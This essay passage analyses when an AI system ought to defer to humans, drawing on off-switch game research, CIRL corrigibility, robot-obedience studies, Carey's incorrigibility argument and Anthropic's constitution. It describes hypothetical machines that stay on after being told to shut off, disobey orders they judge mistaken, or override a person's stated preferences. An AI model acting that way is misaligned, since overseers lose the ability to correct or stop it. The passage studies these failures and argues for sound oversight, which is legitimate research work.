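Deferring is worth more than 2p − 1 only if q is greater than p, and more than 0 only if q is greater than 1 − p. The machine's own best guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. So when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the machine should defer only if the person is right more often than it is.

In Goldberg's study of psychiatric diagnosis, the rule was right 70% of the time and the average psychologist was right 62% of the time. With p = 0.70 and q = 0.62, acting is worth 0.40 and deferring is worth 0.32.

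A machine could do better by deferring selectively. Suppose that in one case in ten the person has noticed something like a broken leg and is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that the machine can recognize these cases, perhaps because she says she is sure. (If her overall hit rate is 62%, she is right about 58% of the time in the other cases.) Deferring when she has noticed something is worth 0.65 per case, and acting in the rest is worth 0.40, so the average is 0.425.

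All these figures depend on p being correct. If the action is actually good only 55% of the time but the machine still estimates 70%, acting is worth 0.10 and deferring 0.17.

| | Always act | Always defer | Defer only in the recognizable tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate of 70% is correct | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.425 |
| The true figure is 55% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The machine would make the same calculation in both rows and conclude that it shouldn't always defer, so its own confidence can't settle the question. Someone has to check how its past estimates turned out. Selective labels make this check harder too, because when a person stops an action, nobody learns whether it would have been good.

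Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, but that raising its uncertainty too far, to be safe, will make it ineffective.

As in the earlier example of chest pain, hit rates are a poor guide when one mistake is much worse than the other. If a bad action is worth −10 instead of −1, and the machine is correctly 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.9 − 1, or −0.1. Deferring to someone who is right 62% of the time is worth about 0.18, which is better than either acting or doing nothing. She blocks enough bad actions to make up for the good ones she also blocks.

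### Asking often and asking again

The threshold leaves out the time a person spends answering questions. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be too annoying to use. If each question takes up the owner's time, a useful machine has to act without asking when little is at stake or its estimate is very reliable.

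Freedman and Gleave also show that the original result can fail when the game has more than one round. Suppose the machine proposes a harmful action in the first of 100 rounds and the person tells it to shut off. Switching off would give up 99 chances to find something useful to do, so a machine that only maximizes expected value may stay on and propose another action. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves the problem in this example. The person can then reject one proposal without ending the game, so the machine can infer from an order to shut off that she has no better use for it.

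These machines' failures are fairly mild, since they usually pause or ask again and seldom carry out the action the person has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest treating willingness to accept correction as a matter of degree. That seems reasonable for a household robot, but it is less reassuring if someone has ordered the machine to shut off because its judgment is faulty.

### When each side sees something different

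In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows, as well as her own preferences. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side private information. In their example, a machine helps someone delete files from her computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is meant for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

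| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **She has the old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **She has the new version** | −1 | +5 |

If the machine decides alone, it does best by running only the old code, which is worth 0.5 on average. If it always asks and the person decides from what she knows, she should approve only when she has the new version, which is worth 1 on average. The best policy is for the machine to run old code without asking and to ask about new code, with the person again approving only if she has the new version. This is worth 1.75 on average, because it avoids the crash, a loss of 5, and keeps the gain of 3 that she would otherwise have turned down.

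Both sides in this example want the same thing and reason perfectly, yet the machine should sometimes act without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision. The same is true if one side can tell the other everything it has observed.

This last result supports the second step of the argument for the person on the spot, that she can't pass on her private information in words. If she could tell the machine everything she knows, it would lose nothing by deciding itself. But the proof leaves out human error, so it doesn't show that a person with tacit knowledge will use it well enough to justify deferring to her.

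Giving the person more information can also mean that the machine should defer less often. In a variation of the example, the machine should always ask when the person knows only the first digit of her system's version number. Once she knows the full number, she can judge one of two kinds of code much better, and the best policy is to ask only about that kind. The average value rises from 1 to about 1.33, while the machine asks half as often. How often a machine defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves someone.

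Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs in such a game may not capture everything the person wants. If they don't, a machine that avoids being switched off to maximize those payoffs may harm her.

The person also has to understand why the machine is asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. Taking an item from the shelf would have an expected value of −840. The operator can't see the damage and thinks there is a 70% chance that the job is safe and worth +430. She expects an average gain of 49, so she would tell the robot to go ahead. In Tong's model the robot can only act or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. Since the robot expects her to approve, it takes the item without asking, and the shelf's contents probably fall into the aisle.

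If she knew that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she would take the question as a warning and stop the robot. A real robot should just report the broken bracket. But some of what a machine detects will be harder to explain, and if it asks about everything, its questions are useless as warnings.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

People often give orders that don't serve their own aims. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. In the paper's model, an action's value is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. She sometimes orders the wrong action, especially when it is nearly as good as the right one. The second robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and picks the action with the highest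 estimated value.

If this robot's model of the person is right and it estimates her preferences in the best way, then in every round it does at least as well on average as it would by obeying. It does better overall unless she always gives the best order. In simulations, the robot's advantage over obedience grew and it obeyed less as it learned. The more erratic the person was, the more the robot eventually gained by disobeying, but the longer it took to learn her preferences.

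This is very close to replacing a judge with a model of the judge, which also improves accuracy by removing random errors. Either method can do worse than the person if she was responding to something the formula leaves out.

Milli and colleagues tested that possibility by removing features from the robot's model. Suppose a kitchen robot's model covers taste, price and cooking time but not allergies. If its owner orders it to leave out the peanuts, the order will look like a mistake. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked relevant features could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better than one that always obeyed.

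The robot may be able to detect a missing feature from the orders alone. Milli and colleagues had it obey the first ten orders and check whether the preferences that best fitted each order would have led it to choose the same action. If its model is adequate, the two actions should nearly always match. If many orders fit no preferences the robot can represent, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

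This safeguard is useful, but a model can be wrong without making the orders look strange. Milli and colleagues also found that the theoretically best method can go wrong if the robot misjudges how error-prone the person is. A simpler method, which picks the weights that make her orders most likely, chooses the same actions whether or not the robot makes this mistake. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

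### No outcome to check values against

Researchers can test a model of an admissions officer against students' later grades, which don't depend on the officer's judgment. Milli and colleagues could score their robots only because they had generated the simulated person's preferences themselves. No agreed outcome shows what a real person should have valued.

If Alice refuses the hotel and Rob infers that she would have loved it, asking her afterwards may not settle whether he was right. Her answer would be another of her own judgments, perhaps with the same error, and staying at the hotel might have changed what she likes. Contradictory choices can show that she has made a mistake, but not which choice was the mistake.

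Systematic errors are harder to deal with than random ones, because a model copies them. In the Hodgkin's disease study, researchers could detect them only because they knew how long the patients had lived. A machine that learns people's values from what they do has no comparable outcome to check against. A smoker's daily cigarette purchases alone don't show whether she wants to smoke or wants to quit and keeps failing.

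A machine that attributes too much to human error has the opposite problem. In Freedman and Gleave's example, a machine is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes, and serve you vanilla.

Neth thinks this undermines the main attraction of the off-switch game, which was that designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly because an uncertain machine would let people correct it. Once people can make mistakes, however, whether the machine defers depends on its initial assumptions about their preferences, and those may be just as hard to get right. I find this persuasive as a criticism of the guarantee, though a machine that is unsure about people's preferences should still be easier to correct than one that is certain.

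Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that a shutdown button should work even if the machine's initial assumptions or its model of what people want contains serious errors. Carey suggests that a small, separately verified part of the system should watch for shutdown commands and override everything else, and that the machine should have no incentive to remove that part.

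### Oversight as protection against a flawed machine

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, justifies human oversight partly by the possibility of such errors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in January and uses to train the models, says that imperfect training could give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model being aware of it. Anthropic therefore wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning."

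This is narrower than obedience. The model may object, and may refuse to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to prevent the appropriate people from stopping or retraining it.

Some of the document's reasons for caution resemble the argument for deferring to the person on the spot. It says that Claude often has limited context, can't always verify what people say, and may be the target of deception. A person who knows more about the situation could correct for these problems, and researchers could test how often people do.

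The argument from flawed values doesn't require people to predict better than the model. Askell and colleagues consider four cases. If a model accepts oversight, people lose little when its values are good and can prevent a disaster when they are bad. If it doesn't accept oversight, things may go well when its values are good, but only by luck, and the result could be catastrophic when they are bad.

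The studies that compare people with rules measure only accuracy on a chosen criterion, and a points table has no aims that could conflict with the public's, so they don't test this argument. A machine could predict more accurately than people in every such study and still have flawed values.

The argument depends on how reliable the overseers are and what they aim for. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model has flawed values and would do 100 units of harm if nobody stopped it. If its values are good, accepting oversight loses 1 unit of benefit. Perfect oversight would then prevent 5 units of harm on average and lose 0.95 units of benefit. If the overseers caught only one flawed model in five, they would prevent 1 unit of harm on average, barely more than the loss. Overseers with bad aims could make oversight harmful. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a model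 that always submits to control is only as safe as the people who control it.

Evidence that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes case by case is relevant, but it doesn't settle how well they can catch a flawed model. Overseers can look at thousands of decisions together, test the model on invented cases and switch it off while they investigate. The hospital that turned off its sepsis alerts during the pandemic could see that something had changed without having to diagnose each patient better than the program did.
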